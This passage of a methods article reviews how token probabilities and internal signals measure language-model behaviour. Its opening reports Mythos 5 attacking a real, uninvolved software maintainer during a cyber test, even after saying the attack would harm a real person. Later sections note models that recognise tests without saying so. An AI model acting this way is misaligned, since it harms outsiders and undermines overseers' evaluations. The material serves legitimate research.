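In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model described its targets as simulated, then tried to attack a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to compare the model's actions with its answers to direct questions.

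During long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary that the model continues from. Järviniemi and colleagues edited this summary to add clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They tested nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and let the model resume the task 25 times at each. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

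With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still went on with the attack in every run, counting attempts and preparations. With the attack rate at its maximum, a slight weakening of the tendency could have gone undetected. When the team also added a section to the summary explicitly forbidding the attack, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

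The size of the gap between a model's answers and its behavior depends on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. Only three models, all from Anthropic (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5), showed a clear gap when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. A question that mentions harm may invite a cautious answer, much as some yes/no questions invite a yes.

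A model's answer can also depend on when it is asked. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every step. As the task went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence for this had not grown stronger. Its answer before resuming the task therefore does not reliably show what it would have answered while attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not know enough about that training to test this.

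Actions also need careful interpretation. A later model, Opus 5.5, never continued the attack, but it wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its conduct. Its restraint may have depended on that suspicion, and reading a model's reasoning is not a dependable way to check this. While working through a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, in 45% of runs it answered that the exercise was a test of its conduct. The later question may have prompted the idea, or the model may already have had enough information to recognise the test without mentioning it.

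## What can token probabilities show?

Researchers can read token probabilities without asking the model a follow-up question that might suggest an answer. The probabilities also show how close the model came to answering differently. But each probability applies to an exact sequence of tokens, and many things besides the construct being measured can make one sequence more probable than another.

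### Turning probabilities into scores

In the invented flanker experiment, normalised confidence fell from .98 to .58. This score can't rise above 1, so differences near the top of the scale look small. The log odds between two answers have no such limit:

log odds = ln(*p*(A) / *p*(L))

This gives ln(.93 / .02) = 3.84 for XXCXX and ln(.55 / .40) = 0.32 for BBCBB. Zero means the two answers are equally probable.

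The choice of scale can decide which of two effects looks larger. Suppose an associated word raises confidence from .50 to .60 for hard words and from .95 to .99 for easy ones. The effect is larger for the hard words when measured in confidence (.10 against .04), but about four times as large for the easy ones when measured in log odds (1.65 against 0.41). Neither scale is the correct one, so a claim that an effect is stronger in one condition than another is safer if it holds on both scales.

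For an answer of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the string log probability and the perplexity are:

log P = ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ

perplexity = *e*^(−log P / *n*)

Log probability and perplexity can also disagree. A two-token answer with token probabilities of .2 and .3 has a log probability of −2.81 and a perplexity of 4.1. A five-token answer with a probability of .5 at every step has a log probability of −3.47 and a perplexity of 2.0. The model would produce the short answer more often, but it assigns a higher average probability to the tokens of the long one.

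When the allowed answers are numbers, a researcher can compute their expected value, which is each number multiplied by its probability, added up and divided by the total probability of all the allowed numbers:

expected value = Σ *x* · *p*(*x*) / Σ *p*(*x*)

In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) used this score when they had GPT-4o mini rate 96,800 journal articles from 1 to 4. In one of their examples, the rating 4 has a probability of .3, while 3 and 2 have .1 each. The expected value is (4 × .3 + 3 × .1 + 2 × .1) / .5, or 3.4, although the model would most likely write 4. Across the articles, expected values correlated slightly more closely with expert scores for the submitting departments than the written ratings did. But an expected value hides the spread, since a model that puts all its probability on 3 gets the same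 score as one that splits it evenly between 2 and 4.

These scores can also be noisy. Shaki and colleagues report that GPT-3 returned the same distribution every time it received the same prompt. But when Thelwall and Yang sent GPT-4o mini one request five times, the probability of a 3 was .82 twice and .92 twice, with the same written reply in all four cases. The error in a single reading from a model on a company's servers may therefore be larger than the effect under study.

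### What else makes a string probable

In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) list word frequency, length and tokenisation among the factors that affect a string's probability. They also point out that people tend to write about what is new or unusual, so models learn from text that leaves out much of what everyone knows.

The usual remedy is a minimal pair, two items that differ only in the feature under test. "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny" contain the same words, so word frequency and length are equal, and the difference in probability mostly reflects who is likely to tutor whom. Kauf and colleagues also used pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are less well matched because one of the last words may be more common than the other.

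In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain why it is informative to compare the probabilities of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version with the same message. In their account, the log probability of the grammatical sentence is roughly that of its message, meaning how likely anyone is to express that thought. The log probability of the ungrammatical version is roughly the same, minus a penalty for the error. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the message's contribution and leaves the penalty.

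Suppose a common message has a log probability of −20, a rare one has −35, and a grammatical error lowers either by 5. Each grammatical sentence is then more probable than its ungrammatical version (−20 versus −25, and −35 versus −40), but the common message with an error (−25) is still more probable than the rare message without one (−35). Hu and colleagues found a real case of this in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

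The researchers tested GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3 70B on pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. The models scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences and tried to separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical by score, no formula did better than .75 on a measure where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That measure equals the share of correct choices between a random grammatical sentence and a random ungrammatical one, so comparing sentences within the original pairs improved accuracy only modestly.

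A psychological experiment can apply the same logic more strictly by keeping the answer fixed and changing only what comes before it. In a priming test, the researcher compares the probability of "yes" after an associated word with its probability after an unrelated one. The frequency, length and tokenisation of "yes" are the same in both conditions, but the two preceding words may still differ in frequency, so they need to be matched for it.

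If the answers have to differ, researchers can correct for word frequency. The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) subtracts each token's log frequency from its log probability in context and averages the results. A common word with a frequency of .01 and a probability of .05 in context scores ln(.05 / .01), or 1.61. A rare word with a frequency of .0001 and a probability of .01 in context scores 4.61, because the context made it a hundred times more likely.

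Averaging over tokens can also give a less likely word a lower perplexity than a more likely one. If a model splits a rare word into three tokens, the last two may be almost certain once the first has appeared. With probabilities of .01, .9 and .9, the word has a perplexity of about 5. A one-token word with a probability of .1 has a perplexity of 10, although the model is about twelve times as likely to produce it.

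### Several wordings for one answer

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe a confound that minimal pairs don't always remove. Their example is a question about what to use for submerging oneself in water, where "whirlpool bath" is the correct option and "puddle" is one of the wrong ones. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" may get a higher probability than the correct option even though the model's most probable answer was a good one.

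Their correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". If the question raises the probability of "whirlpool bath" from .00001 to .002 and that of "puddle" from .001 to .01, the ratios are 200 and 10, so the correction selects "whirlpool bath", the right answer. They compared this ratio with the raw probability and the average log probability per token on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on three multiple-choice tests.

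| Test | Raw probability | Average per token | Ratio to neutral phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science questions) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

The ratio did best on most of the study's tests, but each formula did best on one of these three. Switching formulas changed the same model's accuracy by up to 25 percentage points, more than many of the cognitive effects researchers report from token probabilities.

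*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023), a reply published two years later, showed how to check whether competing wordings could change which answer is most likely. The check is to add up the probability of all the allowed answers and see how much is left. If "whirlpool bath" has .55 and "puddle" has .35, only .10 is left for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be .45, still below "whirlpool bath".

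The same reasoning puts limits on the flanker result. For each string, .05 of the probability went to outputs other than the letters A and L. If all of that belonged to other ways of writing A or L, normalised confidence would be between .93 and .98 for XXCXX and between .55 and .60 for BBCBB. The conditions would still differ by at least .33, so competing wordings could not explain the difference.

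Listing the options in the prompt raises their total probability. With the options listed and two worked examples added, competing wordings could have changed at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' predictions. But listing the options also made some base models considerably less accurate. For the models that did benefit, Holtzman and colleagues' correction generally lowered accuracy, so correcting for a confound that has already been removed can distort the score.

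An answer may also have a low probability because the model would phrase its reply differently. When Thelwall and Yang asked for a bare rating, one reply began "Score: 3". The probability of "3" was about .0006 at the first token, because the model was about to write "Score", and .997 at the fourth token, where the rating appeared. A researcher who read only the first token would have found almost no support for an answer the model was nearly certain to give. Chat models are especially prone to this problem because their replies often include polite phrases and formatting.

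### Five effects in GPT-3

Shaki and colleagues were early to use token probabilities in place of reaction times. They read the five most probable tokens that OpenAI's service returned, and skipped the few prompts where none of the five was an allowed answer. To keep the model's confidence below its maximum, they put 5, 10 or 15 spaces between the letters of each word, as an experimenter might blur a word on a screen.

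The test used 300 words of four to six letters, in three wordings. The table shows average confidence after an unrelated word, then after an associated one.

| How the prompt presented the first word | Four letters | Five letters | Six letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a statement that it is a word | .56 → .76 | .62 → .81 | .66 → .81 |
| As the answer to a question | .78 → .85 | .81 → .85 | .81 → .85 |
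| On a line of its own | .79 → .74 | .79 → .78 | .78 → .76 |

Shaki and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 attends more to the first word when the prompt presents it as relevant. But the large effect with the first wording could come as much from unrelated words lowering confidence as from associated words raising it. In the table, confidence after an associated word with that wording (.76) was no higher than confidence after an *unrelated* word with the other two (.78 and .79). Psychologists separate these possibilities with a neutral condition, such as a row of crosses in place of the first word, but this experiment had none.

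"Yes" was also the right answer for every word in the table. Higher confidence could mean that GPT-3 recognised the word better, or that an associated word made it more likely to answer yes to anything. The experiment included 100 strings of consonants, but GPT-3 rejected them with a confidence above .99, which is so close to the ceiling that a small shift towards yes would not have shown.

The statistics look stronger than they are. The analysis left out words that scored above .99 in both conditions or below .6 in both. This rule doesn't favour priming, since it treats the conditions alike, but it probably enlarges the average difference by removing words that had little room to show one. For the four-letter words in the first wording, 79 words remained, but the test had 946 degrees of freedom, which is possible only if every variation in punctuation counted as a separate observation. The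 difference of .20 is large enough to remain significant under a stricter test, but the small reversal from .79 to .74 (*p* = .005) may not be.

Wording mattered for the other effects too. People find it easier to compare two things when the larger one also appears in larger print. Shaki and colleagues used capital letters in place of large print. GPT-3's confidence about animals rose from .67 to .74 when the capitals matched the animals' real sizes. For numbers, matching capitals raised confidence from .79 to .83 when the question used "smaller" and "larger", but lowered it from .88 to .82 when the question used "less" and "greater".

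Their test of the link between numbers and space was more convincing. People respond faster to small numbers on the left and to large ones on the right, which psychologists call the SNARC effect. GPT-3 had to answer "left" or "right" depending on whether a number was odd or even, and its confidence was lower when the side matched the number's size (.68 against .82). When the prompt also asked whether the number was greater than five, the effect appeared in the same direction as in people (.89 against .45). Shaki and colleagues conclude that size has to be relevant to the task for the effect to appear, as in some experiments with people. The comparison used only seven or eight number words, but changing one feature of the task tested an explanation, which more trials of the original task could not have done.

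GPT-3 showed the distance effect for animals and numbers, but the reverse for months. Neighbouring months probably occur together in text more often than distant ones, which could make questions about them easier. Shaki and colleagues note that the same should hold for neighbouring numbers, yet GPT-3 was more confident about distant numbers. Frequency alone therefore can't explain both results, unless people write about numbers and months differently.

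For anchoring, Shaki and colleagues changed the measure and recorded only GPT-3's most probable answer. The prompt was computer code that mentioned a small number (10 to 29) or a large one (71 to 90), then had GPT-3 fill in the length of a string of 40 to 60 symbols. In the simplest version, the average estimate was 41.5 after small numbers and 41.3 after large ones. In two other versions, the average was clearly lower after large numbers, which is the opposite of anchoring.

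As with the flanker strings, the most probable answer can hide a change in the probabilities. Suppose that GPT-3 gives 40, 45 and 50 the probabilities .5, .3 and .2 after a small anchor, and .4, .3 and .3 after a large one. The most probable answer is 40 both times, but the expected value rises from 43.5 to 44.5. Such a shift could have gone unnoticed in the simplest version, though it would hardly explain the reversals in the other two. In those two, the anchor was the correct length of another string, so the model may have treated it as an example rather than an irrelevant number. The conclusion that GPT-3 shows priming but not anchoring is based on comparing an implicit signal for priming with an explicit output for anchoring.

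### The fan effect

In the wider literature, too, different effects have been tested with different measures. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier experiments on language models in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*. All the priming studies they reviewed used token probabilities, while all but one of the studies on theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe) used the models' written answers. If language models seem to show one of these effects more reliably than the other, the difference in measures may be part of the reason.

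Roberts and colleagues tested six models for the fan effect, in which people take longer to recognise a fact when its parts also occur in many other facts they have learned. They gave the models a list containing half the members of a category, such as birds, then asked whether a particular bird was present or absent and read the probabilities of those two words. For birds not on the list, Mistral and SOLAR gave "absent" a lower probability the more typical the bird was, so it would tend to be lower for a robin than for a penguin.

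The other four models showed no significant effect, and neither Mistral nor SOLAR showed it for birds that *were* on the list. Roberts and colleagues suggest that a model can find a listed bird directly, so there is no uncertainty for the effect to influence. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They also excluded probabilities below a cut-off, which they chose from the data and which differed between models.

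A second experiment used invented facts that placed people in locations, such as a nurse in a studio. Mistral and SOLAR again gave a lower probability to a combination being absent when the person appeared in more of the facts. The facts were random, which helps rule out typicality in the training data as the only cause. However, the experiment included only the two models that had already shown the effect. Roberts and colleagues describe SOLAR as built from Mistral, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models.

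### Closed models and reasoning models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its full probability distribution at every token. For closed models, researchers depend on the provider's API, which in late 2026 often returns no token probabilities.

OpenAI returns log probabilities for some models when reasoning is off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user obtained 20 alternatives per token from GPT-5.4 but reported a failure with its smaller "mini" version. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported that the list was empty when they required answers in a fixed data format, which an experimenter might do to make scoring easier. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says the restriction on reasoning models goes back to o1-preview. OpenAI's general reference for developers still lists "none" as a level of reasoning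 effort, but the page for one of its strongest models, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists only levels from low to max. If the restriction still applies, that model's token probabilities are unavailable.

Anthropic accepts requests written for OpenAI's software but ignores their log probability settings, according to its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page. The request goes through without an error message, so a script that doesn't check for log probabilities could run a whole experiment before anyone noticed they were missing. Google's equivalent interface returns an error. Jiri_Podivin asked about it on Google's developer forum, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, and learned that Gemini did not yet support log probabilities there. Both restrictions concern the OpenAI-compatible interfaces, and a provider's own interface may differ.

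Even with full access, probabilities from a reasoning model need different treatment, because the same prompt *x* can lead to many different pieces of reasoning *r*. The overall probability of an answer *a* is an average over all of them:

P(*a* | *x*) = Σ P(*r* | *x*) · P(*a* | *x*, *r*)

Suppose a model concludes A in 70% of its attempts at BBCBB and then gives A a probability of .99, while in the other 30% it concludes L and gives A a probability of .01. The overall probability of A is .7 × .99 + .3 × .01, or about .70. A researcher who reads the probability after the reasoning in a single attempt will find .99 or .01, and either number mostly shows that the model is about to repeat a conclusion it has already written down.

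The researcher has to run the model many times and average the results to recover the .70. Counting the written answers from those runs gives nearly the same result, so the token probabilities add little. They become informative again if the researcher switches reasoning off, but they then measure a different way of using the model. Reasoning can greatly improve accuracy, as it did on the flanker task, so a weakness measured without it may not apply to the model as people use it.

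In closed models, researchers can use repeated sampling instead of token probabilities when the answers are short, but this works badly for rare answers. An answer with a probability of .001 appears about once in a thousand replies, so distinguishing it from one with a probability of .0001 takes thousands of runs. Sampling is infeasible for a whole sentence with a log probability of −40, so experiments that compare such sentences need a model whose probabilities the researcher can read.

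## Which other internal signals can serve as measures?

A language model computes token probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. The last layer's activations determine the probabilities for the next token. With an open-weight model, researchers can also work out which part of the prompt changed a probability, follow the prediction from layer to layer, or read and change the activations. Closed models usually allow none of this, though researchers can often still count reasoning tokens.

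### Attribution to parts of the prompt

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a prompt contributes to the probability of an answer. The simplest method removes one part and measures how the probability changes. But the change can depend on which other parts remain, so a more thorough method adds the part to every possible combination of the others and averages the changes. This average is the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf introduced in 1965 to analyse voting.

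Suppose a prompt has only two parts, an anchor and a question, and the answer of interest is "60%".

| Parts in the prompt | Log probability of "60%" |
|---|---|
| Neither | −7 |
| Anchor only | −6 |
| Question only | −5 |
| Both | −2 |

Adding the anchor raises the log probability by 1 when the question is absent and by 3 when it is present, so the anchor's Banzhaf value is the average, 2. The better-known Shapley value also averages these changes, but with weights that depend on how many parts are already present.

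*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) applied this method to six small open models with up to 7 billion parameters. The first version, from November 2025, called the results Shapley values, although its formula already gave every combination equal weight. The revised version calls them Banzhaf values.

Each prompt had four parts: an opening scene, a number (such as the result of a spinner), a question about whether some percentage was higher or lower than that number, and a final question asking for an estimate. Five questions concerned the share of United Nations members that are, for example, Asian or French-speaking. The models received each question with the numbers 10 and 65, and again with another pair 55 apart. Valencia-Clavijo also ran the African-countries question from the original human experiment, but left it out of the totals because it might have been in the models'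 training data.

Valencia-Clavijo computed the string probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, rescaled the 101 probabilities to add up to 1, and used them to calculate the expected answer. The higher anchor raised the expected answer in 58 of 60 comparisons, and both exceptions came from Llama-2-7B. The table summarises the ten comparisons for each model.

| Model | Average rise in expected answer (points) | Comparisons with a negative change in attribution | Composite score |
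|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 24.3 | 1 | 9.83 |
| Phi-2 | 5.6 | 1 | 5.89 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.4 | 3 | 4.60 |
| GPT-2 | 10.6 | 3 | 2.89 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 21.4 | 4 | 1.32 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 7.4 | 8 | −1.95 |

The rise is consistent enough to show that the number in the prompt affects the model's expected answer, but it is less certain that this effect is anchoring. After the number 65, Llama-2-7B's expected answer was between 61 and 66 for all five questions, so the model may largely have repeated the number it had just read. In that case the probabilities would spike at 65 and change little elsewhere, but we can't see that from the expected value alone.

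The attribution results are harder to interpret. Valencia-Clavijo averaged each anchor's Banzhaf value over all 101 answers, then subtracted the low anchor's average from the high anchor's. In GPT-Neo-125M this difference was negative in eight of ten comparisons, although the expected answer rose in all ten.

The two results are consistent. Suppose the only possible answers are 20% and 60%. A low anchor adds 1.0 to the log probability of 20% and 0.2 to that of 60%, an average of 0.6. A high anchor adds 0.1 and 0.7, an average of 0.4. The high anchor's average contribution is lower, even though it favours the higher answer. The averaged attribution measures how much the anchor makes percentages in general more probable, but doesn't show which percentages gain. Comparing the anchor's Banzhaf values for high and low answers would have tested anchoring more directly.

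This weakness also affects the composite score, which adds the two changes together. A rise of 20 points in the expected answer contributes at most .20, while a change in attribution can contribute almost 1. As a result, Phi-2 ranks second and Falcon-RW-1B fifth, although Falcon's answers moved nearly four times as far. If both changes have small enough *p*-values, the score also adds .15 when their signs match and subtracts .15 when they differ. But both changes are calculated from the same log probabilities, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

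The score also weights each change by its *p*-value, which comes from a paired *t*-test on the 101 answers. The test treats the answers as independent observations, but they all come from the same few prompts, and the probabilities of answers such as 61% and 62% are likely to rise and fall together. Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges this dependence and says the *p*-values apply only to these prompts. The test also measures whether the answers became more or less probable on average, not whether high numbers became more probable relative to low ones. This is how a 53-point rise in Llama-2-7B could fail to reach significance while a 1.5-point rise in Phi-2 was highly significant. To show that the effect holds beyond these prompts, a test would have to treat the questions as the observations, and there were only five.

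Attribution also has the more general problem of relying on incomplete prompts. Fifteen of the 16 versions of each prompt lacked at least one part, and a model may treat such fragments quite differently from the complete text.

### Attention scores

Attention is the operation that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads. To update a token, a head computes weights for that token and every earlier one, which add up to 1, and combines information from these tokens in proportion to their weights. In the flanker task, a researcher could check how much weight the heads give to the centre letter of BBCBB just before the model answers. If some heads normally pick out the centre but spread their weight over all five letters in conflicting strings, the model may have trouble finding the centre.

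A large attention weight doesn't show that a token influenced the answer, because the information the head takes from it may hardly matter. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2. At full weight, the first token's information would change the log odds by 0.1 and the second's by 2. Their contributions are then 0.08 and 0.40, so the token with the smaller weight has five times the effect.

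In later layers, the activations at the position of the C already contain information from other tokens, so a head that puts weight on that position may be using that information rather than the letter itself. Large models also have thousands of heads, so some will fit almost any hypothesis by chance. Researchers can guard against this by choosing heads using one set of items and testing them on another.

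### Changes from layer to layer

The logit lens converts an intermediate layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) used it to follow predictions through a forward pass, which is one run through all the layers. They wanted to know whether a tempting wrong answer leads at first, as it may in people. For example, someone asked for the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before Springfield.

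They defined two measures, "change of mind" and "time to decision". Suppose that the right answer is Springfield, the wrong answer is Chicago, and the log odds of Springfield against Chicago at the four layers of a toy model are −0.5, −2, 1 and 3. The change of mind is 2, Chicago's largest lead before Springfield overtook it. The time to decision is layer 3, the first layer from which Springfield stays ahead.

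The study covered two image models and 18 base language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. The language models named capitals, classified animals (a whale is a mammal, not a fish), judged logical arguments and completed sentences about people whose gender was unusual for their profession. Both measures were generally higher on items with a tempting wrong answer, but the measure of switching from the tempting answer to the right one did not follow this pattern for logical arguments or professions. Mid-sized models switched most clearly. On the capitals task, GPT-2 favoured the tempting city throughout, while the largest Llama 3.1 always favoured the right one.

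A second experiment compared layer-by-layer measures with human data, including response times, the keystrokes of people typing the names of capital cities and the mouse movements of people classifying animals. Hu, Lepori and Franke first predicted these data from the last layer alone, using the model's uncertainty and the probability and rank of the correct answer. They then added one layer-by-layer measure at a time. Many of these additions improved the prediction, and many also did when the starting point was a middle layer. Larger models matched people better on logical arguments but worse on classifying animals.

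This is a stricter test than a simple correlation because it shows that the layers contain information about human difficulty that the final probabilities lack. However, the study tried many combinations of models, measures and tasks, and some had few items (19 animals, only six of them atypical). Predicting which items are hard for people also doesn't show that models process them in a similar way. For example, a capital city that people seldom write about could take people longer to recall and a model more layers to produce, but for different reasons.

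The logit lens can mislead because training doesn't require a model's early activations to make sense when converted this way. An early lead for Chicago may therefore be an artefact. Where a model had a "tuned lens", which learns a separate conversion for each layer, Hu, Lepori and Franke used it and got similar results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some text positions corrupted the readings of a newer lens, Anthropic's Jacobian lens. In preliminary tests, a version that mostly discards the groups of activations with poor readings was more reliable.

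### The length of the reasoning

Researchers use the number of reasoning tokens as a stand-in for processing effort, although it is a property of the text that the model writes. Earlier comparisons with human reaction times gave mixed results. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, the match became closer when the models could explore several lines of reasoning. The effort setting strongly affects token counts, but it may matter less for such comparisons. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the reasoning budget of two GPT-OSS models did not change how well their effort matched that of people.

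But a model may write more about the problems that take people longer without using the extra length as people use the extra time. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed published data to separate how much models write from how they use that length. On 400 visual puzzles, the correlation between reasoning length and the time people took ranged from .16 to .30 across five models. For DeepSeek-V3, which answers without separate reasoning, the correlation between output length and human time was −.05.

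Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, perhaps because many of those who failed gave up early, whereas the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so this compares different models and doesn't show that any one model writes more when it fails. The pattern was similar for a set of intuitive questions. In a third task, about relations between things, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed each group separately, although each model made only five to eight errors.

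Reasoning can also get longer without making progress. Failed attempts at the third task contained more repeated phrases, even at the same length. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that some of the longest reasoning by the model QwQ consisted of repeated small formatting changes. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 solved up to 93% of mathematics problems when its reasoning was of moderate length, but 44% in the longest tenth of cases. Accuracy fell much less in QwQ, so unusual length can be a stronger sign of error in one model than in another. The share of steps that lead nowhere may be a better measure. It predicted correctness more reliably than length did in all ten models that *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) examined.

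If a model writes more in one condition than in another, that is reasonable evidence that the condition is harder for it, provided the researcher has checked the text for repetition. Similar lengths are weaker evidence that the conditions are equally hard, because a model may do extra work without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

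### Probes and other ways of reading activations

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of an imaginary AI with three neurons, whose average activations are 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when it processes text about cats. These averages define a direction, and a simple probe scores new text by multiplying each activation by the matching average and adding the results. Activations of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 score 0.585, while 0.1, 0.9 and 0 score 0.08, so the first text is more likely to be about cats.

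A probe could help explain the flanker result. If it can identify the centre letter of BBCBB from the activations even when the model answers L, the activations contain information about that letter, and the error probably arises later. But a probe picks up anything that distinguishes its training examples, which may not be the property the researcher had in mind.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, trained probes on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to distinguish biased from neutral conditions in four families of bias. One family, judgment, included anchoring. The first probes were more than 99% accurate, but only because they had learned to detect an extra instruction to think carefully, which appeared in the neutral prompts but not the biased ones.

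In the redesigned experiment, both prompts contained guidance of the same form. One version encouraged the model to rely on a mental shortcut, for example by describing past cases as a reliable guide, and the other warned that past cases were not reliable. Accuracy was between 93.9% and 99.8%, depending on the family. A probe trained on one model did no better than chance on the other.

The new design removes the most obvious confound, but the two prompts still differ in wording, often by a "not", and a probe that detected this difference would be just as accurate. For social bias in Llama, accuracy peaked in the third of 80 layers, which is early for anything more complex than wording. To show that a probe detects bias, researchers could test whether it predicts which answers will be biased when the prompts contain no guidance.

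Other tools turn activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions. The descriptions can still differ in informative ways from what a model writes. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated more than 5% of the time that the model recognised it was being tested. In most of those evaluations, the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned a test.

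In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it was becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly, because a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less about what it is doing. An experimenter should still treat a description as a hypothesis and check it by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their case studies.

### Interventions

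A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. In the flanker task, they could replace the activations that encode the centre letter of BBCBB with those from a string with B in the centre. If the answer shifts from A (the answer for C) towards L (the answer for B), the model was using that information. If the answer doesn't change, the model may not have used the information, or it may have had the same information in other activations.

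Huang and colleagues used activation steering. For each family of bias, they separately averaged the activations for prompts that encouraged the shortcut and for prompts that warned against it. The difference between the two averages was a direction, which they subtracted from the activations while the model answered 100 test items. They tried 31 steering strengths at three layers of each model. At the settings that best balanced reduced bias against lost ability, the share of biased answers fell by 26 to 32%.

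Most of the reduction in bias seems to come from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction, so it is weak evidence that the models use the representations the probes found. In the control conditions, random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of bias worked about as well on the others. The main search also covered only layers 0 to 15, although most of the probes were most accurate around layer 40, so it did not test the layers where the information was easiest to read.

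Disturbing a model can damage its other abilities. Steering against judgment bias lowered Qwen's scores on 25 unrelated benchmarks by an average of 19 percentage points, and a model may lose a bias because it answers worse in general. Llama's scores fell by less than one point on average, so general damage is a less likely explanation for its results. Huang and colleagues interpret the overlap between families as a sign that the directions capture something broad about bias. Adding each direction as well as subtracting it would help to test this. If a direction represents bias, adding it should make answers *more* biased, while adding a random direction of the same size should not.

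## Where do prompted judgments and string probabilities disagree about what a model knows?

Researchers commonly test whether a model has learned a rule of language in two ways. For subject–verb agreement in English, they can give the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. Or they can show it two complete sentences and ask which is better English. The model's answer is a prompted judgment, which linguists call a metalinguistic judgment.

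Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It would have learned as much grammar as any other model, but it couldn't answer a prompt asking whether a sentence is grammatical.

In most of the experiments below, the researchers measured prompted judgments by asking the model a question and comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "1" and "2", rather than having it write an answer. Both measures were therefore implicit, since one used the probability of the sentence itself and the other used the probabilities of answers to a question about it.

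### Early comparisons favoured string probability

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested six models: three sizes of Flan-T5 with up to 3 billion parameters, and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Their four tasks moved step by step away from predicting the next word. The models had to:

- predict the last word of a sentence, such as "wings" in "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings";
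- choose between two last words, as in "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview";
- judge one sentence at a time, such as "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied";
- choose the better of two such sentences.

For each task, Hu and Levy measured the relevant probabilities directly and also used three prompts that differed in how much text separated the sentence from the model's answer.

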